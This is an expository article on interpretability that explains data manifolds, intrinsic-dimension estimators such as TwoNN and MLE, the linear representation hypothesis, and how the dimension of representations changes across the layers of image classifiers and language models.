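# Interpreting neural networks through compressed representations of data manifolds

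## Data manifolds, activations and compression: the background

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural high-dimensional data, such as photographs or text, lie on or near a shape of much lower dimension than the space that contains them. Neural networks trained on such data seem to keep some of that structure. For example, a language model's internal representations of the days of the week can lie in order around a circle. Studying these shapes is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work.

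### The shape of a data set

A greyscale photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a list of 1,024 brightness values, or a single point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Moving the camera a few degrees to the left changes nearly all of these values, although only the viewing angle is different. In the late 1990s, for *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, Tenenbaum rendered 10,000 such pictures of one head from viewpoints that ranged over 180 degrees from side to side and 20 degrees up and down. Two angles identify any picture in the set, so the pictures lie on a two-dimensional surface that curves in a complicated way through the 1,024-dimensional space.

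The *ambient dimension* of these data is 1,024, the number of coordinates each point has. A *manifold* is a set that looks like ordinary flat k-dimensional space near each of its points, as a curve does for k = 1 and a surface for k = 2. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of variables needed to locate a point on it, which is two for these data.

A circle makes a simpler example. Take a space with 100 coordinates, choose two perpendicular directions u and v of length one, and collect all the points

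x(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

as the angle θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. Each point has 100 coordinates, and possibly none of them is zero. One angle locates the point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The *linear span*, the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape, is the plane of u and v, which has dimension 2.

People often confuse the intrinsic dimension with the span, partly because the most common tool, principal component analysis (PCA), finds only the span. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Tenenbaum built a test set with 50 coordinates, of which ten were curved functions of five hidden variables (plus a little noise) and forty were pure noise. PCA found the ten-dimensional subspace but did not reveal the five-dimensional manifold inside it.

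At each point, a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space has k *tangent* directions, which run along the manifold, and d − k *normal* directions, which leave it at right angles. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) applies these standard definitions to language models. On the circle, the tangent direction at angle θ is −sin θ · u + cos θ · v. The other 99 directions are normal. One points along the radius, and 98 are perpendicular to the circle's plane. In the photographs, turning the camera slightly is a move in a tangent direction. Painting one pixel of the cheek white produces an image off the manifold, which no camera angle could give.

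Real data fit the definition loosely. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that recordings of neurons are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense, because the recordings are noisy and experimenters sample only a few stimuli. Weekdays in a language model likewise give only seven clusters of points, so researchers have to guess the arcs between them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

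### Layers, activations and two kinds of gradient

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry:

h = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result h is the layer's *activation*, also called its representation. If h has 4,096 entries, each input becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and a data set becomes a cloud of points, so the terms above still apply. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token at each layer. When sentences differ only in the day they mention, their vectors trace a *concept manifold*, the shape of that one concept.

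Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how wrong the outputs are, and gradient descent changes each weight w by a small step against the slope of the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Training consists almost entirely of repeating this step many times.

That slope is a gradient with respect to weights. Interpretability researchers also use gradients with respect to inputs, and a network with a single neuron shows the difference. Let f(x) = β σ(w·x), where w·x is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) and σ is the ReLU. While the neuron is active,

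- the gradient with respect to the input x is βw;
- the gradient with respect to the weights w is βx.

The input gradient, which lists how the output would change if each pixel changed, points along the weights w. The weight gradient points along the data, so each training step adds some multiple of the training inputs to w. This is how structure in the data gets into the weights.

If every training input lies on the circle, every update to w lies in the circle's plane. The part of w that points out of the plane then keeps its random starting value, unless the training rule also shrinks weights. The trained network's input gradient will include these leftover components, which point in directions in which the data never vary.

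### Concepts as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that a network stores each concept as one direction in activation space, and the concept's intensity as the length along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version most later work cites. They call a property of the input a feature. If features have directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Their main argument for the hypothesis is that layers consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction with one dot product, while a nonlinear code would take several layers to undo.

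A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *Superposition* is the use of these extra directions to store more concepts than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

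Features whose arrows are not perpendicular interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, a feature that is fully on produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can remove the positive ones. This works only when few features are on at once.

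Curved shapes do not fit the view that each concept corresponds to one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Projecting a point on a circle onto one direction in its plane gives a cosine, and two different angles generally have the same cosine, so one direction is not enough to distinguish all positions. The plane's two coordinates are not separate concepts either, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

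Mackey and colleagues observe that the mismatch also appears in tangent directions. If a concept is stored as a direction, more of the concept means a longer activation vector, so the activation lies in the tangent space at that point. On a circle centered at the origin, the activation points along the radius, perpendicular to the tangent, so its projection onto the tangent is zero.

Circular features challenge only part of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that representations lie along one-dimensional lines, but not the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of representations (a sum with few nonzero terms). Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the earlier definition had combined two ideas, and argued for keeping the idea that features add and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A circular feature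 can satisfy both conditions. Bhalla and colleagues likewise model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. A direction is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. Superposition is still possible in this model, with almost perpendicular subspaces in place of almost perpendicular directions.

Bending also lets a later layer read off more functions of a quantity linearly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives the example of a quantity z between 0 and 1. If z sits on a gentle arc, a later layer can read off z with one linear operation, but not z² or z³. To make every polynomial up to degree p readable this way, the curve has to wind through p + 2 dimensions. So a concept with intrinsic dimension 1 may span five or ten dimensions, and the extra ones are not necessarily noise.

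Researchers have not agreed on one statement of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Circular features contradict the strong form, and the weak form is hard to falsify. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the working position that the strong form is almost certainly false for language models but directions remain a good approximation for many features, which seems about right.

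### Three meanings of compression

Researchers mean at least three things when they say that networks "compress" their data. Compression can mean that the data can be described with fewer variables than they have coordinates. It can mean that the network has become less sensitive to directions that do not matter for its task. Or it can mean that the network has lost information that no later layer can recover.

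The angle describes the circle exactly, using one variable instead of 100. Adding a layer that leaves the plane unchanged and multiplies components perpendicular to it by 1,000 would not move any data point, so one angle would still suffice. But the network would become much more sensitive to 98 irrelevant directions.

For the other two meanings, take inputs made of two independent numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, with a label that depends only on a.

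| Layer output | Variables needed | Sensitivity to b | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b/1000) | still two | 1,000 times lower | none |
| (\|a\|, b) | still two | unchanged | the sign of a |
| a alone | one | zero | all of b |

The top row is the easiest to misread. It still contains all of b, since multiplying by 1,000 restores it, but a dimension estimate that ignores very small variation will count only one variable. Rounding to two decimal places also erases b, while rounding to five lets us recover it to two accurate digits.

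Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021) study this loss of sensitivity in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*. Their data fill the whole input space, but the labels vary only along some directions. When a network with one hidden layer starts from very small weights, training makes the weights grow mainly along those directions (feature learning), and the network becomes nearly insensitive to the rest. If the weights start large, they barely move (lazy training), and this compression does not occur. Paccolat and colleagues distrust the information-based meaning of compression because information is ill-defined in a network with no randomness and the conclusions can change with the method of estimating it. They consider the effective dimension of a representation a more robust measure.

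### From manifold learning to language models

Manifold learning took off with the 22 December 2000 issue of *Science*, which published two algorithms for recovering curved surfaces from data. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) presented Isomap, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures distance as the shortest path through the links, and lays the points out in a few dimensions while preserving those distances as well as possible. From 698 face images of 4,096 pixels each, Isomap recovered three coordinates that correlated at 0.90 or better with left–right pose, up–down pose and lighting. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (Roweis and Saul, 2000) presented the other algorithm, which describes each point as a weighted mix of its neighbours and looks for a flat layout that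 keeps the same weights. A commentary in the same issue, *The Manifold Ways of Perception* (Seung and Lee, 2000), connected both algorithms to the old puzzle in vision of how a constantly changing image can still look like one object.

In the 2010s researchers shifted their attention from the data to the representations that networks learn. Word vectors became famous in 2013 for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, but it worked inconsistently. Lee and colleagues recall that one widely used set of vectors scored 75 percent on early analogy tests and under 30 percent on a larger one. In vision, researchers began to treat all the views of a dog as one manifold and all the views of a cat as another. Chung and Abbott review work in which layers of a network change the size and dimension of such manifolds until a flat boundary can separate them.

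The idea that models represent concepts as directions spread quickly after 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Researchers turned to curved geometry in the same years. Engels and colleagues published their work on circular representations in 2024. A year later, Modell and colleagues showed that colours and calendar dates form loops in a commercial text-embedding model, and that the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in GPT-2, in very nearly the right order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such loops and curves to how often words occur together in text.

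By 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire was calling the subject "neural geometry", and its *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists examples from language, image and genomic models. There is no longer much doubt that curved shapes exist, but it is less clear how far a given shape carries over from one model to another. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) started from the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents character counts along a curve. The paper found similar curves for bracket depth and table columns in every model it tested, but the curves for indentation and the size of numbers were far more twisted in one model than in the other two.

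### The order of work

Finding out how much of a network's compression can be inspected takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to measure whether the data or the activations lie near a manifold, and of what dimension, because a curve-fitting program will return a curve even if they don't. The statistics of the training data may then be enough to predict the manifold's shape, and the prediction is worth writing down before anyone looks at a plot. The next step is to find the manifold in the activations, with or without labels for the concept. When there are no labels, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.

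A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, can test whether the property can be read from them. Testing whether the network uses that property requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Input gradients show which input directions the output responds to, including directions in which the data never vary. Repeating these measurements throughout training shows when the compression appeared and whether the weights had to change to produce it.

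## Checking whether the data lie near a manifold, and of what dimension

Any finite set of points lies on a smooth curve, because a curve can wind through all of them. So a thousand photographs always lie on some one-dimensional manifold, and we learn nothing about photographs from this. Data can contradict the manifold hypothesis only if the hypothesis limits how large and how sharply bent the manifold may be, and how far from it the data may lie.

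### What the hypothesis can mean

The strictest form of the manifold hypothesis is that every data point lies exactly on one manifold of dimension d. Sensor noise alone is enough to make this false. A looser form requires only that the data lie near the manifold, for example that the average squared distance from a data point to the manifold is below some tolerance ε.

Both forms assume that one dimension fits the whole data set. A third form allows a union of several manifolds, which may differ in dimension. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) adopts this form, following a remark by Lerman and collaborators that empirical data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one. Handwritten digits make this plausible. A series of small changes in slant and thickness can turn any 1 into any other 1, but most shapes halfway between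 a 1 and an 8 are not digits.

### A test with a guarantee

The usual way to limit bending is through the manifold's *reach*, the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply anywhere or if two separate stretches of it nearly touch.

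Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, constructed an algorithm that tests the near-manifold form. The user chooses a dimension d, a maximum volume V (length for a curve, area for a surface), a minimum reach τ, a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of error δ. The algorithm takes random samples and returns one of two answers:

- some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C lies within mean squared distance Cε of the data;
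- no d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ lies within mean squared distance ε/C of the data.

The constant C depends only on d. The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. For borderline data both statements can be true, and then either answer counts as correct. A "yes" therefore guarantees only that a manifold exists, which may be larger, more sharply bent and a worse fit than the user asked for.

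The number of samples needed does not depend on the ambient dimension, so in principle the test is no harder for large photographs than for small ones. Apart from constants, the number is

n ≈ (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², with N = V (1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

For a surface with area 1, reach 0.1 and tolerance 0.01, N is 1,100 and n is about 200 billion. The number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with n. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) add in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that the proof does not give values for key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. The proof also assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, which rules out consecutive video frames. The result is best read as showing that the hypothesis is testable in principle.

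### Estimating the dimension

In practice, most researchers skip the test, assume a manifold and estimate its dimension. The simplest estimators use PCA and count the directions needed to explain a set share of the variance, typically 95 percent. PCA on a whole data set finds only the span, so local PCA is applied to each point together with its K nearest neighbours. It counts the principal directions with large enough variance in each neighbourhood, commonly those above 5 percent of the largest variance there, and averages the counts over all points to estimate the dimension.

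On a circle, the number of directions local PCA counts depends on the length of the arc examined. A short arc is nearly straight, so almost all its variance runs along the tangent and local PCA counts one direction. A longer arc varies more along the radius. For evenly spread points, the radial variance passes the threshold of 5 percent of the tangent variance when the arc covers about 97 degrees, and local PCA counts two directions for longer arcs.

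Another family of estimators counts neighbours. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows like rᵈ, so doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. This scaling requires r to be small enough that the manifold is nearly flat and the data density nearly constant within that distance.

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, turns this growth rate into a formula. Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ be the distances from a point x to its k nearest neighbours. Given Tₖ, each of the closer neighbours falls within a fraction u of that distance with probability uᵈ. The value of d that makes the observed distances most probable is

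d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, …, k − 1.

Levina and Bickel averaged these local estimates over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani proposed averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. If two points have local estimates of 2 and 6, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 3.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the first two neighbours, so that the neighbourhood is as small as possible. Call their distances r₁ and r₂, and let μ = r₂/r₁. Given r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds some value m exactly when the first neighbour lies inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/m, which takes up a fraction m⁻ᵈ of the volume. So

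P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

The density of the data has dropped out, which is the attraction of using a ratio. Differentiating gives the probability density d·μ^−(d+1), and for n points the log-likelihood is

n ln d − (d + 1) · Σ ln μᵢ.

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives d̂ = n / Σ ln μᵢ. The published method fits a straight line to the same distribution and gives nearly the same estimate for large samples.

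Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which sum to 1.097, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.097, or about 4.6. Replacing 1.60 by 1.30 raises the estimate to 5.6, and replacing 1.60 by 2.50 lowers it to 3.2. Replacing 1.05 by 1.01 changes it only slightly, to 4.7. Large ratios dominate the sum, and they often come from isolated points at the edge of the data. For this reason, Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) discarded a tenth of the data when they ran TwoNN in *HomID*.

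The standard error is roughly d/√n, so the uncertainty is about two dimensions either way with five points and about 2 percent with 2,000. This includes only the error from random sampling.

These formulas give a dimension whether or not the data lie near a manifold. Suppose half the data lie on a curve and the other half on a separate three-dimensional manifold. The average of ln μ is ½(1 + ⅓) = ⅔, so TwoNN gives a dimension of 1.5, which is wrong for every point. Some newer methods estimate the dimension from diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise, instead of from neighbour distances.

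### How the estimates go wrong

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, ran eight estimators on 18 manifolds of known dimension, with 100 random samples for each setting. These are their average results for three of the estimators with 2,000 points:

| Data | True dimension | Local PCA | MLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, even sampling | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
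| Sphere, even sampling | 20 | 19.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Sphere, uneven sampling | 20 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Helix in three dimensions, no noise | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Helix in three dimensions, with noise | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The neighbour-based estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high, because 2,000 points are sparse in 20 dimensions and the neighbourhoods are no longer small. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of increasing dimension and found that the underestimate grew drastically. Real data are never evenly spread, and uneven sampling lowers the estimates further. All three estimators gave about 6 for a 20-dimensional sphere when the points were concentrated in some regions.

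Noise pushes the estimates up, and collecting more data makes this worse. With 500 noisy points on the helix, TwoNN gave 2.8, and with 2,000 it gave 3.0, the full ambient dimension. As the sample grows, the nearest neighbours get closer, until the gaps between them are smaller than the noise, and at that scale the noisy points spread in all three dimensions.

Shrinking a sphere increases its curvature but left all eight dimension estimates almost unchanged, because a fixed number of neighbours still covers the same share of the sphere. Curvature in many directions does distort the estimates when there are few points. For a three-dimensional manifold that curves through all six dimensions of its space, local PCA gave an estimate of 5.8 with 500 points and 3.1 with 2,000. When the data are both noisy and strongly curved, no neighbourhood size may work well, since a small neighbourhood contains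 mostly noise and a large one is no longer flat.

The choice of neighbourhood size K matters even on easy data. On 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere, local PCA's dimension estimates rose with K and the MLE's fell, though both were fairly stable between 20 and 50 neighbours. Das and colleagues made the task harder by building manifolds that look the same from every point but bend differently in different directions. On four of their five test manifolds, all six estimators they tried did worse than on earlier benchmarks.

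Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend two estimators as defaults, TwoNN and CA-PCA, which is a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature. They suggest also using DANCo when the two estimates differ. DANCo compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated data of each possible dimension. They also advise trying many neighbourhood sizes and looking for a range in which the estimate is stable.

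Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's own results on real data are a reason to avoid CA-PCA for inputs with many coordinates. For the 698 face images from the Isomap paper, which should need three variables, TwoNN gave 3.5, the MLE 4.3 and CA-PCA 25.7. For 6,742 handwritten 1s, where the accepted range is 8 to 11, the three estimates were 13.0, 9.0 and 84.7, in the same order. For recordings of spoken letters, with an accepted range of 16 to 22, they were 9.1, 14.3 and 54.2. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that hundreds of small variances add up and inflate the PCA methods' estimates, which could also happen with network activations, since they have thousands of coordinates. Plain DANCo also did badly, often returning nearly the ambient dimension. Its good values in the comparison (4, 10 and 19) came from earlier studies that used an adapted version. For activations, it seems safer to start with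 TwoNN and the MLE, with the MLE run at several neighbourhood sizes. Both can be expected to underestimate the dimension if it is above ten or so.

### Images

The best-known estimates for image data come from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which applied the MLE, with the averaging of reciprocals, to standard image collections. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, the estimate was 26 with three neighbours, 38 with five, and 43 with ten or twenty. The estimates ranged from 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Changing the number of neighbours hardly affected the order of the collections, though it nearly doubled the estimates.

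To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They held all but ten of the numbers at zero and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog. These pictures have an intrinsic dimension of at most ten, however many pixels they have, and the estimates settled near ten as the number of pictures grew. This is a good test because the pictures are as complicated as photographs and the answer is known. But it only supports the method at ten dimensions, and the MLE underestimates higher dimensions, so the figure of 43 for ImageNet is more believable as a rough lower bound than as a count of variables.

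Pope and colleagues also showed that intrinsic dimension affects how much data a classifier needs. They trained classifiers to tell generated pictures of basenjis from generated pictures of beagles. Raising the number of the generator's free inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of training pictures needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the free inputs held at 128, made little difference.

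A single dimension estimate for ImageNet assumes that all its images have the same dimension, which is doubtful. In 2023 Brown, Caterini and colleagues tested the union form of the hypothesis on several image data sets. According to Schulte and Rügamer's summary, images of one class seemed to form a connected set, images of different classes lay on separate sets, and the estimated dimension varied from class to class. Different estimates do not prove different dimensions, since classes also differ in how evenly and densely they are sampled. Still, estimating each class separately takes little extra work and avoids averages like the 1.5 above.

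### Token embeddings

A language model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each input token. Robinson and colleagues asked whether all the embeddings in a vocabulary could lie on a manifold. Around each token, they counted the other tokens within distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope is the local dimension. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant while r is below the reach, so a significant change in slope counts against the manifold hypothesis at that token.

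They also tested a weaker hypothesis, which allows a manifold to have thickness. A long, narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1 as r grows. Robinson and colleagues call such a space a fiber bundle and prove that its slope never rises as r grows. A significant rise is therefore evidence against this hypothesis too.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Expected by chance | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
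|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 108 | 5 |

The significance level was 0.001, so a correctly calibrated test would reject about one token in a thousand by chance even if every neighbourhood were regular, and the reported counts are not far above that. Robinson and colleagues state that they accounted for multiple testing but do not describe the correction. If the p-values they list are uncorrected, a strict correction (dividing a 5 percent error rate by the number of tokens) leaves two rejections in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one each in Mistral and Pythia. The reported counts for the weaker hypothesis are lower, with 19 rejections in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

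So at least one exception in each model probably remains. That is enough to contradict the claim that the whole vocabulary lies on one gently curved manifold, but it does not show that irregular neighbourhoods are common. A rejection can also mean that the manifold bends more sharply than the test allowed, since Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The spread of local dimensions is stronger evidence against a single manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531, which is wider than estimation error around one value should produce. This spread is still compatible with a union of manifolds.

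Llemma's median of 4,096, equal to the ambient dimension, is not a reliable estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by 0.017 percent, so the median indicates that the nearest tokens are all at almost the same distance. In addition, 32,016 tokens are far too few to map a manifold of that dimension.

Some rejected tokens, such as "affect", "wins" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity causes the irregularities. They also predict that prompts containing such tokens will produce less stable answers, but they did not measure any answers. The test concerns a model's input table, so it has little bearing on whether one concept, such as the day of the week, traces a smooth curve at a later layer.

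### Whether text can have a dimension

Schulte and Rügamer make a more basic objection: taken strictly, the dimension of a language model's token embeddings is zero. Their argument starts from a standard definition. Let p(r) be the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of x. The *pointwise dimension* at x is the limit of

log p(r) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. On a curve p(r) shrinks in proportion to r, and the limit is 1. On a surface it shrinks like r², and the limit is 2. But a vocabulary is finite, so each token that occurs at all has some fixed probability, say 0.001, and a ball around its embedding contains at least that much probability however small the ball. At r = 10⁻³⁰ the expression is at most 3/30 = 0.1, and in the limit it is zero.

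The possible vectors at later layers also form a set of dimension zero. There are infinitely many possible prompts, but they can be put in a list, because each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary. A model without randomness assigns one vector per layer to each position in each prompt, so the possible vectors can be listed too, and any set of points that can be listed has dimension zero.

The proof is correct, but it seems to apply equally to images, since there are only finitely many images of a given size if each pixel takes one of 256 values. Schulte and Rügamer reply that light varies continuously and is rounded only when a camera records it, whereas words are discrete to begin with. This reply depends on what the data are sampled from rather than on how they are stored, and it also works for some text. Time and colour vary continuously, and the words for years and colours label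 points on those continua. A curve through GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century can therefore be a good model of time, even though GPT-2 receives only whole years. The argument is much weaker for a vocabulary as a whole, because nothing lies between "chemist" and "Disney".

The other way out is never to let r reach zero. If n(r) is the number of data points within distance r of x, the dimension between two radii a and b is

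log(n(b)/n(a)) / log(b/a).

If 1,000 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.006 apart. A ball of smaller radius centred on one point contains only that point, so the count stays at 1 and the dimension is zero, as Schulte and Rügamer's proof requires. Between radii of 0.1 and 0.2, the count rises from 31 to 63, which gives a dimension of 1.02, close to the circle's true dimension of 1. The proof therefore does not rule out a scale-dependent dimension like this one, because the zero holds only at distances smaller than the gaps between points.

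A dimension that depends on the range of distances has no single correct value. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that researchers who use such an "effective dimension" have no standard definition of it. GPT-2's embeddings have a median dimension of 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones, and neither figure means much without its range of distances. The range also has to be wide enough for the slope to settle. Comparing estimates across a network's layers raises further problems because distances change from layer to layer.

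Many concepts have too few values for these methods. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Each day's two nearest neighbours are then equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the TwoNN formula divides by zero. Evidence that the days form a loop has to come from their order and from experiments on the points between them.

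## Measuring compression layer by layer

Each layer of a network represents a data set as a cloud of points. A *layer profile* plots the estimated dimension of each cloud against depth. In most trained networks, the curve rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. For image classifiers, a theorem published in 2026 rules out interpreting the rise as the network expanding its data, and the curve alone is not enough evidence that the fall shows compression. Researchers had taken the curve as a direct view of both processes for several years.

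### How to make a layer profile

1. Choose a set of inputs, usually between 500 and 10,000, and run them all through the network.
2. Record one vector per input at each layer. For an image classifier this is usually the layer's whole activation. For a language model it is usually the vector at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text.
3. Estimate the dimension of each layer's cloud, with the same estimator and the same number of neighbours throughout.
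4. Repeat the estimates on random subsets of the inputs. Points in a smaller sample are further apart, so this shows how much the estimates depend on distance.
5. Plot the estimates against relative depth (the layer's number divided by the number of layers), so that networks of different depths fit on one graph.
6. Do the same for control networks.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the curve comes from the architecture alone. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so it shows what the curve looks like without any generalisation to new data. For language models, researchers also shuffle the words of the input text.

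### Image classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues popularized the method in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). They applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaging the estimates over categories. In the 13 VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell to around ten at the output.

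In the last hidden layer, just before the output, estimates of dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer mistakes on new images, and the correlation between the estimate and the test error was 0.94. Since the estimate needs only training images, Ansuini and colleagues suggested using it to judge how well a network generalises when no test set is available. But 14 networks from three related families are not much evidence, because the newer designs differ from the older ones in many ways besides dimension.

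The control experiments are more informative:

| Network | Training data | TwoNN profile |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | rises, then falls |
| VGG-16 | none (random weights) | nearly flat |
| Small network | MNIST digits | falls, with no early rise |
| Small network | MNIST with random brightness added to each image | rises, then falls |
| Small network | MNIST with shuffled labels | rises in the second half |

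PCA did not show the effect of training. Ansuini and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 90 percent of the variance and got similar profiles for the trained and untrained VGG-16. In the trained network's last hidden layer, they needed about 200 directions, while the TwoNN estimate of the dimension was 18, which suggests that the activations lie on a strongly curved shape.

In the same year, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, measured dimension at a small and a large scale in two smaller classifiers. Both estimates rose and then fell with depth, and doubling the width of the layers in one of the networks hardly changed them. Their untrained networks did not have flat profiles, however. In an untrained ResNet, the small-scale estimate rose almost all the way to the output, so a trained network needs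 to be compared with an untrained one of the same architecture.

Recanatesi and colleagues also proposed a reason for the fall. Training on small random batches makes the weight updates noisy. If noise of variance σ² reaches the output weights, the expected loss gains a penalty proportional to

σ² · Σ ‖h‖²,

where h is the hidden activation and the sum runs over the training inputs. Any part of h that the output weights ignore adds to the penalty without helping the network to fit the labels, so training shrinks it. This is compression in the sense of becoming insensitive to irrelevant directions. In a linear network with this penalty, the irrelevant parts disappear completely at the optimum. With ReLUs some of them can remain.

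### The high-dimensional phase in language models

Language models have a similar hump. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models, each with about seven billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. They ran 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections through every model. They estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN that compares the distances to the kth and 2kth neighbours, and chose k from a range in which the estimate was stable.

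The estimates were in the tens. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the estimates stayed low throughout. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so a change in vocabulary cannot explain the lower estimates.

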